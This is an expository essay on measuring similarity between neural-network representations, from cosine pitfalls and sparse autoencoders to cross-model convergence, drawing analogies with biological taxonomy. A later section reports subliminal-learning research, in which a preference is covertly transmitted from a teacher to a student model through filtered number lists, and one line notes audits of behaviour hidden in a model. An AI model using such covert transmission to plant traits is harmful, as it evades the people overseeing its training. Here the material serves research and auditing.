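A neural network computes in layers. Each unit in a layer, called a neuron, multiplies the numbers from the previous layer by a set of weights, adds the results and usually passes the total through a simple function, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs are good. The numbers in one layer are the network's representation of the current input. If the layer has 4,096 neurons, every photograph or sentence becomes a point in a space with 4,096 dimensions.

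People often compare two such points **x** and **y** by their *cosine similarity*, the cosine of the angle between them as measured from the origin:

cos(**x**, **y**) = Σ xₖyₖ / (|**x**| |**y**|)

Here |**x**| is the length of **x**. The cosine is 1 if the two points lie in the same direction, 0 if their directions are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. A high cosine between two words does not necessarily mean that the network treats them as similar in meaning.

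### The same predictions with different cosines

A simple film recommender shows what can go wrong. It learns two numbers for every film and two for every viewer. To predict how much a viewer will like a film, it multiplies the first numbers together, multiplies the second numbers together and adds the results. Now triple the first number for every film and divide the first number for every viewer by three:

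| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| First film | (1, 1) | (3, 1) |
| Second film | (1, −1) | (3, −1) |
| A viewer | (3, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Predicted score for the first film | 4 | 4 |
| Predicted score for the second film | 2 | 2 |
| Cosine between the films | 0 | 0.8 |

The predictions for every viewer stay the same, but two films that had nothing in common now look very similar. Tripling the second number instead would give a cosine of −0.8. We couldn't tell which cosine is right from any amount of data about what people watch.

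*Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus, 2024) makes this point by studying linear models of this kind under two common training rules. Both rules penalise large numbers so that the model doesn't fit chance patterns in the data. The first penalises only the combined effect of the two sets of vectors, so it still allows the rescaling. In an extreme case, with as many dimensions as films, one permitted rescaling makes the cosine between any two different films exactly zero.

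The second rule penalises the two sets separately. In the example, the squares of the numbers for the two films and the viewer add up to 14 before the change and 22 after it, so the two versions would no longer score equally in training. The second rule determines the cosines uniquely, but Steck and colleagues left open whether those cosines match similarity of meaning. They proved their results only for linear models, but expected deep networks to have the same problem or a worse one, because different layers may have different penalties.

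*In Defense of Cosine Similarity*, a 2026 reply, attributes the problem to training a model with one measure and comparing its vectors with another. It recommends fixing the length of every vector at 1 during training, which removes the freedom to rescale if the vectors point in enough different directions. With only the two films above, this would fail, because (3, 1) and (3, −1) have the same length, so a model could shrink both to length 1 and adjust the viewers to match. A third film at (1, 0) would prevent this, since the stretch changes its length by a different factor. The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest, since Steck and colleagues had also proposed training with the cosine from the start.

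### What each repair treats as meaningless

A deep network has more of this freedom than the recommender. If a layer's numbers go straight into the next layer's weighted sums, we can multiply them by any invertible matrix, apply the inverse to the next layer's weights, and get the same outputs. One could therefore argue that a measure of similarity between networks should ignore all invertible linear changes, as Mahalanobis distance does for organisms.

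Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proved that an index that ignores all invertible linear changes can fail to distinguish between very different layers when those layers are wide. Suppose two networks, each with a layer of three neurons, are shown pictures of a cat, a dog and a truck, so that each layer represents each picture as a list of three numbers. The first network puts the cat close to the dog, and the second puts the cat close to the truck. As long as no picture's list in either network is a weighted sum of the other two, some invertible matrix turns the first network's lists into the second's. The index must therefore give both networks the same score when it compares them with any third network. The same thing happens whenever a layer has at least as many neurons as there are examples, which is common in image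 networks.

Kornblith and colleagues preferred an index that ignores only rotations, reflections and changes of overall scale. It is called *centred kernel alignment*, or CKA. The researcher records how similar each pair of examples is within one network, does the same for the other network, and checks how well the two tables of similarities agree. In its linear form, this comes to

CKA(**X**, **Y**) = ‖**Y**ᵀ**X**‖² / (‖**X**ᵀ**X**‖ ‖**Y**ᵀ**Y**‖)

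**X** and **Y** have a row for each example and a column for each neuron, with each column's average subtracted, and ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. For example, suppose we triple the first coordinate of four inputs at the corners of a square, (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). Canonical correlation analysis (CCA), an older method that is unaffected by any invertible linear change, gives the original and stretched points the maximum score of 1. Linear CKA gives them 0.78.

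To compare the indices, Kornblith and colleagues trained ten copies of an image network from different random starting weights. For each layer in one copy, they looked for the most similar layer in another copy and checked whether it was in the same position.

| Index | Changes it ignores | Correct layer found |
|---|---|---|
| CCA (mean squared correlation) | All invertible linear changes | 10.6% |
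| Linear regression | All invertible linear changes to one network, but only rotations and overall scale in the other | 45.4% |
| Linear HSIC (CKA without the division) | Rotations only | 22.2% |
| Linear CKA | Rotations and overall scale | 99.3% |

CCA did no better than guessing among about ten layers. The gap was much smaller for transformers, the kind of network used in most language models. Every index did reasonably well on them, and one version of CCA was among the best.

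CKA's success suggests that the relative scale of different directions is not accidental. Kornblith and colleagues point out that scale affects training, since networks learn fastest along the directions in which their inputs vary most. Separately trained copies also tend to share the directions of largest variation, so distances between examples come out similar. This is good evidence that ordinary training usually produces similar relative scales. It is weaker evidence that the distances reflect meaning, because the similarity could come from the shared training method, just as taxonomists who all measured in centimetres would get matching distances.

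In *Latent Communication in Artificial Neural Networks*, Moschella (2024) avoids comparing coordinates directly by choosing some inputs as anchors and describing every other input by its similarity to each anchor. If one network's space is a rotated version of another's, each input has the same description in both. Moschella could often join the first half of one network to the second half of another without further training. If similarity is measured by cosine, however, tripling one coordinate would still change the descriptions.

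Kiho Park, Yo Joong Choe and Victor Veitch took a different approach in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (2023). A language model chooses its next word much as the recommender scores a film. It has a fixed vector for every word in its vocabulary, computes a vector for the text so far, and gives a high probability to words whose vectors have a large product with the text vector. Any invertible linear change to the word vectors can therefore be cancelled by a matching change to the text vectors, so the angles between word vectors are arbitrary until somebody chooses an *inner product*, the rule that defines lengths and angles.

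Park and colleagues base the choice on concepts that can vary freely of one another, which they call causally separable. "King" can change to "queen" or to the French "roi", and making both changes gives "reine", so gender and language are separable. Changing English to French and changing English to Russian are not, because a word can't undergo both at once. The *causal inner product* is one that makes the directions of separable concepts perpendicular. Park and colleagues compute it as

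⟨**x**, **y**⟩ = **x**ᵀ **C**⁻¹ **y**

where **C** is the covariance matrix of the word vectors over the whole vocabulary. If the four corners of the square were a vocabulary, tripling the first coordinate would put 9 and 1 on the diagonal of **C**. The product of (3, 1) and (3, −1) would then be 9/9 − 1 = 0, so the two words would be perpendicular both before and after the change.

This repair treats every invertible linear change as meaningless, but it avoids the problem with wide layers because a vocabulary has many more words than its vectors have dimensions. It depends on Park and colleagues' assumption that knowing a randomly chosen word's position on one concept doesn't help you predict its position on a separable one. That assumption doesn't fix the relative scale of the concepts, so they choose the simplest option. Most of the separable concepts they tested in the language model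 LLaMA-2 came out nearly perpendicular, which is informative because computing **C** doesn't require labeling any concepts.

Cosine similarity ignores a vector's length, which may also be a mistake. Researchers can change a language model's behaviour by adding a *steering vector* to its representation. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained a single steering vector that makes a model do four different tasks, depending on which of four lengths the researcher gives it. Two vectors with a cosine of 1 can therefore make a model do different tasks. Hewitt also found pairs of vectors that each steer towards one task but together steer towards an unrelated one. Hewitt searched for all these vectors deliberately, so they don't show that a model's ordinary concepts behave this way.

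### Are any axes special?

Most networks apply a function to each neuron separately, which makes the neurons' own axes special. Rotations seem harmless when the next step only takes weighted sums, but they can change the result of such a function. Suppose two neurons have the values (1, −1), and the network replaces negative numbers with zero, which gives (1, 0). If we rotate (1, −1) by 45 degrees first, we get about (1.41, 0), which has no negative numbers to replace. Rotating back then gives (1, −1) instead of (1, 0). With this function, we can still reorder the neurons, or multiply a neuron's input by a positive number and divide its output by the same number, but we can't freely mix neurons.

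Anyone who studies such a layer neuron by neuron is therefore using axes that have a special role in the network's calculation. A taxonomist had no such reason to prefer body length to total length. However, these axes may not correspond to anything people have a word for.

In 2023, most researchers thought that individual neurons did not correspond to single concepts. Anthropic (2023) described the neuron as the most natural unit of computation but not "a natural unit for human understanding", because many neurons respond to several seemingly unrelated things. Its example was a neuron in an image network that responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was *superposition*, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons stores them along almost perpendicular directions, so each neuron helps represent many concepts. This is possible because there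 can be far more almost perpendicular directions than exactly perpendicular ones.

If that is right, researchers have to find the directions themselves. Their main tool has been the *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that learns a long list of directions, called a dictionary, and rewrites each representation as a sum of just a few of them:

**x** ≈ z₁**d**₁ + z₂**d**₂ + … + zₘ**d**ₘ

Each **d** is the direction of one feature, and its z measures how active that feature is. Nearly all the z's are zero for any given input. Requiring few active features rules out most rotations. For example, if only one of two features is active, as in (1, 0), a 45-degree rotation gives (0.71, 0.71), where both are active. Training usually also fixes each direction's length at 1, which rules out rescaling.

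Units still matter because the autoencoder learns by reducing the squared distance between **x** and the sum. If someone tripled one coordinate of the original network and compensated in the next layer, errors in that coordinate would count nine times as much, and the autoencoder might learn a different dictionary.

### Do two dictionaries agree?

If sparse autoencoders found the features a network really uses, two of them trained on the same network should find the same ones. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs on the same data in the same order, changing only the random seed, which determines the starting weights. They then paired each feature in one dictionary with a feature in the other to maximize the average cosine. They did this once using the directions that detect the features and once using the directions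 that represent them in the sum. They counted a feature as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a cosine of at least 0.7 each time.

By this standard, two dictionaries of about 33,000 features each for the small language model Pythia 160M shared only 42 per cent of their features. Two dictionaries of about 131,000 features each for Llama 3 8B, a much larger model, shared 30 per cent. Paulo and Belrose also trained nine dictionaries on Pythia and found that about 35 per cent of the features in one had no match in any of the other eight.

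Many of the unshared features were easy to understand. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, but the closest match in the other dictionary responded to fragments of longer words. A researcher who trained only the second autoencoder might never have learned that the country-name feature existed. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up a network's activity rather than a full list of the features the network uses.

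The figures depend on how the dictionaries are designed and trained. Longer training increased the agreement, while larger dictionaries and more active features reduced it. Dictionaries with an older design, which penalises activity instead of allowing a fixed number of active features, agreed more often. Earlier studies of GPT-2 that used this design and smaller dictionaries reported that over 90 per cent of features were shared. The cut-off of 0.7 is a cosine, so it has the same problem as the film recommender, where a harmless change of scale moved a pair's cosine from 0 to 0.8.

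Researchers can make dictionaries more consistent by training them to agree. Marks and colleagues trained two autoencoders together this way in 2024, and Paulo and Belrose report that it improved the results. But once dictionaries are trained to agree, their agreement is no longer independent evidence that the features are real.

*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) offers a more ambitious defence. Sterkenburg had used a theorem of Jon Kleinberg's to argue that clustering has no clear standard of success, but this paper gives conditions that favour one dictionary of features over others. Suppose that every representation is exactly a sum of at most *K* features from a dictionary of *M*, that different small sets of features never give nearly the same sum, and that every combination of *K* features occurs at enough different strengths. Then no equally well-behaved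 dictionary can describe all the inputs using fewer features at a time, and any dictionary with fewer than *M* entries must sometimes use at least 2*K*. Any other dictionary with the same *M* and *K* contains the same features in a different order. If there are 10,000 features and at most 50 are active at once, for example, a dictionary with 9,999 entries would need at least 100 of them to describe some inputs.

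Someone who had always seen trees beside pavements might invent one word for the pair. They would then need a second word to cancel the pavement whenever a tree stood alone, so they could just as easily have separate words for "tree" and "pavement". Peng and colleagues prove that, under suitable conditions, a dictionary that is too small will still learn the most common true features, and that larger dictionaries will keep these and add rarer ones.

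They tested this on two large models that turn text into vectors, using dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features. About 70 per cent of the features in dictionaries of around 4,000 features had matches in all five larger sizes. Dictionaries trained on different collections of text shared between 26 and 59 per cent of their features, whereas principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variation, mostly found no shared directions. Earlier researchers had found that a broad feature in a small dictionary could split into narrower ones in a larger dictionary. Peng and colleagues predicted that the broad features would return if the dictionary kept growing. In three hierarchies, one of them made up of biological species, the two largest dictionary sizes were best at recovering the features at every level.

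These results may be compatible with Paulo and Belrose's. Peng and colleagues asked whether the features of a small dictionary reappear in larger ones, while Paulo and Belrose asked whether two large dictionaries match throughout. Both results could be true if dictionaries share common features but differ in rare ones, and Paulo and Belrose found that the most frequently active features were the most likely to appear in all nine dictionaries. A match on common features would give little reassurance to someone looking for a rare but dangerous plan. The theorem's conditions are also hard to meet. Real text surely doesn't contain every combination of 50 topics, and Hewitt's steering vectors give reason to doubt that representations are simple sums.

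A feature may make sense to people without being evidence of what a network has learned. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) recall an experiment in which neuroscientists showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner and, because of a statistical error, found brain regions that seemed to respond to human emotions. They report that sparse autoencoders, among other methods, can likewise produce plausible explanations of untrained networks with random weights. Gower had similarly found that clustering random characters gave results comparable to those from real data. The remedy is to run the method on a random network as well and count only what it finds in the trained network but not in the random one.

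### The return of the single neuron

In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, who had helped make the case for superposition, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had given up on neurons too early. Cammarata blamed the confusing neurons of the early image network on faults in its architecture and on weak tools. After ordinary improvements to the architecture, at least 99 per cent of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret. In early checks of the language model Qwen3-32B, which counted a neuron's positive and negative values separately, Cammarata estimated that about 90 per cent of neurons had one main job and another 7 per cent had two related jobs. A further 2 to 4 per cent were not yet understood.

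Cammarata thinks much of what remains comes from neurons extending a job they already have. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata acknowledges that the percentages depend on what counts as one job. For example, one neuron responds strongly to the *Titanic* and weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. That could count as one job or three, and Sokal and Sneath faced the same sort of question when they tried to divide organisms into unit characters.

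*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), written for Anthropic's fellowship programme, looks at what a neuron does instead of what activates it. In a transformer, the layers pass along a running list of numbers called the *residual stream*. A neuron in one of the layers that process each word separately adds a fixed vector to this list, multiplied by the neuron's activity. In Llama 3.1 8B, one neuron is active both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron has the same effect in both cases, making the model more likely to produce "John", even though the inputs are otherwise unrelated.

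Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1 per cent of the cases they sampled. This doesn't confirm Cammarata's 90 per cent, since a neuron could contribute different concepts in different cases without ever contributing two at once. They also found that a neuron's vector keeps roughly the same meaning when moved to most other layers. Changing a fact usually took many neurons, though these generally represented related concepts.

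The strongest evidence comes from predictions. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) at Goodfire, the company where Cammarata works, had AI agents write a short description of each neuron they studied in a newer Qwen model. Using only the description, another model could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95 per cent accuracy. It could also write text that activated the neuron more strongly than anything in a collection of ten billion tokens (words or pieces of words). A description that only summarised familiar examples would be unlikely to make that possible. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons have several unrelated meanings.

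They also found that switching off the weakest 92.2 per cent of neuron activity at each step made the model's predictions only 2.9 per cent worse. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) had already reported that neurons describe a model's activity as sparsely as autoencoders do. If so, a researcher who trains an autoencoder gains little sparsity and can no longer be sure that the axes belong to the network.

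The critique *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) tested this sparsity in 23 open models, allowing the same 2.9 per cent loss. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but more neurons in total. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9 to 21.5 per cent between the smallest and largest models, while the number needed for each token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Even if each neuron has a clear meaning, nobody can read 286,000 of them to find out why a model chose one word. inneratom-ai plans to test Cammarata's 90 per cent figure but has not yet done so.

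Superposition may still occur in the residual stream. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects it there because there is much more need to save space, but not in the neurons, where interference between features would cause too much noise. This fits the argument about axes, because a transformer's design picks out axes for the neurons but largely not for the residual stream. A dictionary might then be the better tool for the residual stream, even if it is unnecessary for the neurons.

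Neurons have at least proved useful. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap chose neurons by what activates them and what they contribute, then used them to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering a model's behaviour with neurons worked about as well as using trained methods. Neurons also helped an auditor find behaviour that other researchers had hidden in a model.

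Using neurons avoids dependence on the random seed of a second network, but the original network was also trained from a random seed. Kornblith and colleagues cite a 2018 study that searched separately trained networks for sets of neurons that could stand in for one another. In the middle layers, it found only very small sets. The study predates newer models and tools, so neurons in modern networks may match better. Until someone shows that they do, the axes that neurons make special in one network may not be the same in another.

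## Shared ancestry or independent discovery

If researchers found matching neurons in two language models, a taxonomist would ask whether the models inherited the similarity or developed it separately. Developers often make a new model by *fine-tuning* an existing one, called the base model, which means training it further on new data. Two models with the same base may both have inherited a feature from it, much as dolphins and cows inherited a backbone from a common ancestor.

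Cladists use inherited similarities to identify groups, and convergence misleads them. But for someone who wants to know whether a concept reflects the world, convergence is the evidence and common origin has to be ruled out. Dolphins and seals became streamlined separately, which is good evidence that the shape suits life in water. A second species of dolphin adds very little evidence because it inherited its shape from the same ancestor as the first. Likewise, a feature found in ten models fine-tuned from the same base model counts as one discovery, not ten.

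### The platonic representation hypothesis

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that networks trained on different data for different purposes are converging on "a shared statistical model of reality". The name comes from Plato's story of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of things. Photographs and sentences are like those shadows, and a network that learns enough from either should arrive at the same model of the world that produced them.

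To compare a vision model with a language model, Huh and colleagues used captioned pictures from Wikipedia. For each picture, they found its nearest neighbours in the vision model and its caption's nearest neighbours in the language model, then calculated the proportion of neighbours the two had in common. Suppose a husky's picture is nearest to the pictures of a wolf and a fox, while its caption is nearest to the captions for the wolf and a sledge. The husky scores 0.5, and the final score is the average over all the pictures.

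Language models matched vision models more closely when they predicted text better, or when the vision models were more capable. Among 78 vision models, those that solved more tasks were also more alike. But the score between vision and language models, which measures the share of nearest neighbours they have in common, reached only 0.16 out of a possible 1. That is far above the roughly 0.01 expected by chance with the test's usual settings of ten neighbours among 1,024 pictures, but more than eight in ten neighbours still differ. Huh and colleagues left open whether 0.16 should count as strong agreement.

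They also gave a mathematical reason to expect convergence. Some networks learn by judging whether two observations occurred close together. Under certain conditions, the product of the vectors for *a* and *b* in such a network ends up equal, apart from a constant, to

ln [ P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b)) ]

Suppose rain occurs in 10 per cent of short stretches of time, umbrellas in 10 per cent, and both in 5 per cent. If they were unrelated, they would coincide in 1 per cent, so the value is ln 5, or about 1.6. If every event produced exactly one picture and one sentence, and no two events shared a picture or a sentence, these frequencies would be the same in pictures and text, and both networks would learn the same products.

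Real pictures and sentences don't correspond so neatly. Huh and colleagues mention that no photograph easily conveys "I believe in the freedom of speech", and they found that vision and language models represented images and their captions more similarly when the captions were more detailed.

"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" suggests three causes for convergence. Fewer representations can handle many tasks than can handle a few, so training on more tasks should leave less room for differences. Larger networks are more likely to be able to learn the best representation, if there is one. Networks also tend to find simple solutions. The first cause depends on the world, or at least on the tasks people set, but the last is a property of the networks themselves. A shared bias toward simplicity could lead them to the same oversimplified concept.

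### Correcting the scores for chance

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that large networks can get high similarity scores without having anything in common. One cause is width. For two layers of independent random numbers, with *d* neurons each and *n* examples, linear CKA is about d/(n + d), which is 0.5 when there are as many neurons as examples. The other cause is depth, because researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. For models with 32 and 24 layers, the best match is the highest of 768 scores, so chance alone can raise it.

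Their correction is to shuffle the captions so that they no longer belong to the pictures, and then repeat the whole calculation many times, including the search for the best layers. If τ is the threshold that only about 5 per cent of shuffled scores exceed, a raw score *s* becomes

(s − τ) / (1 − τ)

or zero if *s* is below τ. A raw score of 0.5 becomes 0.44 if τ is 0.1, but only 0.17 if τ is 0.4.

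Gröger and colleagues applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models. The correction lowered the correlation between linear CKA and the language models' ability from 0.86 to 0.45, but the correlation for the nearest-neighbour measure stayed at about 0.85. Better models therefore increasingly match on which things are neighbours, but there is little evidence that they match on distances. This weaker result could still be useful, since a taxonomist can learn a lot from knowing that a crocodile's nearest relatives are birds without knowing how far apart they are.

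Two later studies also limit the claim. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) reports that agreement falls as researchers add more pictures while keeping the number of neighbours fixed. Among a thousand pictures, a husky's neighbours may be any dogs, but among a million they may all be huskies, so agreement depends on much finer differences. On broad classes, vision and language models agreed almost as much as models of the same medium do, but not on the ordering within a class. Among recent language models, better results on reasoning tests no longer came with greater similarity to vision models. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) found that similarity does keep rising with newer models if the captions are clean and informative. Like the first study, it found that vision and language models remain much less alike than two models of the same kind.

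Networks can also resemble each other on problems they get wrong. Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, gave 800 reasoning problems to language models from eight families. On the nearest-neighbour measure, the models were more alike on problems that most of them got wrong (0.645) than on problems that most got right (0.584). Mathematics was an exception when they measured similarity with CKA. If networks became alike only by getting reality right, the models should have been more alike overall on the problems that most got right.

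Usama and Chang also found that untrained networks had a higher CKA with one another (0.864) than trained ones (0.612), and concluded that much of the similarity comes from shared architecture. But they did not correct for chance. With 800 problems, two layers of 4,096 random numbers would score about 0.84, so architecture may explain little of the untrained networks' score. *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (2026) used a different measure and found almost no similarity between untrained networks.

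### Translating between text models

A more demanding test is to translate one model's representations into another's without matching pairs. Jha, Zhang and colleagues did this in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025), using models that turn a passage of text into a vector. They took a million passages for one model and a million different passages for the other. They trained a translator to produce vectors that a second network could not distinguish from the target model's own. The translator also had to preserve the relations between passages, and translating a vector there and back had to return roughly the original.

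To test a translation, they checked whether the closest of 8,192 real vectors belonged to the same passage.

| Models | Correct without translation | Correct after translation |
|---|---|---|
| Both built on BERT, an older language model | 99–100% | 99–100% |
| Built on different older models | 0% | 82–100% |
| One text model and CLIP, which learned from pictures and captions | Not possible | 0–72% |

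The agreement in the first row looks inherited. The models built on BERT probably agree without translation because they began with the same weights. We wouldn't expect two networks that started separately to use the same coordinates.

The second row is better evidence of convergence, because the translator used only the overall arrangement of each model's vectors. But the translations were much less reliable on medical records, where translating between models built on different older models gave the right match between 1 and 60 per cent of the time. All the models had also learned from human-written text, much of it probably from the same websites.

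### The same data or the same world?

Sceptics think shared data explains most of the convergence. People photograph and write about the things that interest them, so a network trained on either images or text will learn about dogs and chairs rather than quarks. Two networks may agree because they learned from the same culture, even if its categories are a poor guide to anything else. Engineers also copy one another's architectures, so networks can have common ancestry in their design as well as their data.

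Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models*, tested the effect of data directly by training pairs of small networks with the same architecture and varying how many training examples each pair shared. With a few exceptions, more overlap made the networks' representations more similar. They also made a set of pictures that each contained a coloured shape and a digit, and trained pairs of networks on the same pictures but varied the tasks. In one condition, the first network learned to name the shape and the second to name the digit. In another, both learned to name the shape, digit and colour. Networks with more similar tasks had more similar representations.

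Shared data and shared tasks can therefore both make networks similar, although these experiments don't show how much they contribute in large models. Even the pairs trained on no common examples were not fully independent, because Li and colleagues had split one collection of images between them. If that collection had shown dogs only on grass, both networks could have learned to treat grass as part of being a dog.

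A defender of the hypothesis can reply that convergence should strengthen with broader data, such as satellite images, medical scans and protein structures. *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (2025) offers some support. It compared 59 models of molecules, materials and proteins and found significant agreement, even though their inputs were as different as strings of symbols and the positions of atoms in space. This agreement is harder to attribute to photographers' habits, but scientists chose which molecules to record, and some of the models may have learned from the same databases.

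*Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* acknowledges that today's largest models cannot be given completely independent training data, and leaves open how to tell whether models agree because they share data or because they share a world. There is also a philosophical difficulty, since according to *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026), measures based on what varies with what cannot settle what a representation is about. If every dog in the training pictures wears a collar, two networks may agree perfectly about the pictures while both track collars rather than dogs.

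### How much history a network keeps

Some effects of common descent in neural networks are easy to measure. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) describes a 2020 experiment in which researchers copied a partly trained network and trained the two copies separately, with the data in different orders. If the split came late enough, averaging the copies' weights still produced a network that worked well. ResNet-50, an image network, had to complete about 20 per cent of its training before the split. This is a little like how animals whose lineages separated recently can often interbreed.

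Networks can also keep traces of their earlier training after their accuracy has become nearly the same. *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence* (2026) gave pairs of networks different training histories, followed by the same further training. After 10,000 more steps, the average accuracies were 98.6 and 98.5 per cent, but the networks' representations still differed in ways that reflected their histories. The networks also gave different answers on nearly 3 per cent of examples.

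A striking example of inheritance is *subliminal learning*, which Alex Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. A researcher tells a "teacher" model that it loves cats, asks it to continue lists of random numbers, and filters out any reply that contains anything else. The researcher then fine-tunes a "student" model on the remaining lists, and the student becomes more likely to name cats when asked for its favourite animal.

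Cloud and colleagues found that this largely required the teacher and student to have the same base model. They argue that fine-tuning on the teacher's output moves the weights of an identical network in a similar direction to the teacher's, so the student learns the preference as well as the numbers. In a network with different starting weights, the same numbers depend on different connections. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) similarly argues that both networks must have the same accidental links between a preference and small changes in the numbers.

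Later experiments show that relatedness makes a large difference but isn't strictly necessary. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) fine-tuned two students on the same million number lists from a Qwen teacher. The Qwen student named cats in 57 to 80 per cent of its answers, and the Llama student in only a few per cent, compared with none out of 1,000 before training. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer between OLMo and Qwen models in either direction.

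In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) separated the features that related models share. They counted the students that preferred the animal more strongly than every control student did, and measured how much more likely those students were to name it.

| Family | What teacher and student share | Students above every control | Median gain among them (percentage points) |
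|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia | Starting weights, but not data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia | Data order, but not starting weights | 16% | 1.9 |
| Pythia | Neither | 19% | 0.8 |
| OLMo | Same model | 86% | 9.6 |
| OLMo | Starting weights, but not training text | 37% | 2.1 |
| OLMo | Training text, but not starting weights | 48% | 3.4 |
| OLMo | Neither | 37% | 2.5 |

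Some transfer occurred in every row, but it was by far the strongest within a single model. In Pythia, sharing starting weights helped more than sharing the order of the data. In OLMo, sharing only the starting weights gave no advantage over sharing neither. Same-model pairs also had no consistent advantage when students learned from the teacher's probabilities for each next word instead of from its number lists.

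The number lists are useful for studying descent because a liking for cats has no sensible connection with numbers. Biologists value the same kind of evidence, such as a useless stretch of DNA shared by two species, because a similar way of life can't explain it. Strong transfer through numbers therefore suggests that two models are related.

Weak transfer is harder to interpret. Nief and colleagues found that the effect usually disappeared when they changed the student's standing instructions or fine-tuned all its weights instead of a small add-on. Tang and colleagues did get transfer after changing all the weights in a small Pythia model. They also found that the abilities to pass on a preference and to pick one up develop separately during training. One partly trained version of Pythia taught later versions well but learned poorly from other versions, so a failed transfer may show only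 that the student was a poor learner.

### Separating the explanations

To find out why two models share a concept, researchers could compare pairs of models that are more or less closely related. The scores below are invented and are treated as already corrected for chance.

| Pair of models | "Tree" | "Stock photograph" | Link between cats and certain numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same base model, fine-tuned separately | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
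| Different starting weights, same data | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Different starting weights, separate data | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

All three concepts match equally well in models with the same base, so a researcher who studied only those models could not tell the concepts apart. The link between cats and numbers disappears in the second row, which suggests that it was an accident of one base model. "Stock photograph" still matches when the starting weights differ, but it depends on the data. "Tree" is the best candidate for a natural category, because networks learned it without sharing starting weights or data.

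Researchers would have to make the comparison separately for each concept, since common concepts can match when a rarer one does not. The pairs in the last row should also differ in architecture, or "tree" might reflect a bias that both networks have. Untrained networks would provide a further check.

Existing studies have made parts of this comparison. Jha and colleagues compared models with and without a common base, but did not control what data the models shared. Li and colleagues controlled the data but used the same architecture throughout. Tang and colleagues came closest to varying everything, but they measured how well a preference spreads rather than whether two networks have the same concept.

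The case in the last row is the hardest to arrange, because the two sets of data must come from separate sources but still concern the same things. A network trained on no data about trees can't form the concept of a tree, however natural that concept is. One could train one network on birdsong from unattended microphones and another on DNA from feathers. If both separated the same species, neither photographers nor writers could be responsible for the match, although people would still have chosen to study birds. Taxonomists did a similar check when they compared groups based on anatomy with groups based on proteins.

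Researchers also need reliable records of where their models came from. Tang and colleagues had planned to use a published set of Pythia models that were supposed to have different starting weights. They discovered that the models had all started from the same weights, so they had to train new ones.

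## Matching an AI's concept to a human one

Even if unrelated models share a concept, researchers still have to work out which human concept it corresponds to, and how closely. Taxonomists face a similar task when two of them use the same name for different groups of animals, and they can do it without first agreeing on definitions.

### Names without agreed definitions

A zoologist who names a new species normally chooses a *type specimen*, a preserved animal to which the name is permanently attached. The International Commission on Zoological Nomenclature (ICZN) sets the rules for naming animals, and its *Article 61. Principle of Typification* makes the type the "objective standard of reference" for applying a name, even when zoologists disagree about a species' boundaries. The type of a genus is a species and the type of a family is a genus, so names up to the level of family all trace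 back to specimens.

A type specimen, which need not be typical of its species, shows that two zoologists who disagree about which other beetles belong with it are disagreeing about the same species. Sterner, Witteveen and Franz argue in *Alternatives to Realist Consensus in Bio-Ontologies* that this lets taxonomists share data without agreeing on what their names mean. Such agreement is rare. They cite a comparison of 151 classifications of birds published between 1886 and 2014, which contained 19,260 different combinations of a species name and a meaning. Only 11 of these combinations were used consistently by all the authorities.

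Taxonomists compare two groups by choosing among five relations. One group can equal the other, lie inside it, contain it, partly overlap with it or share no members with it. If two groups have the same type specimen, they share at least that member, which rules out the last relation but none of the other four.

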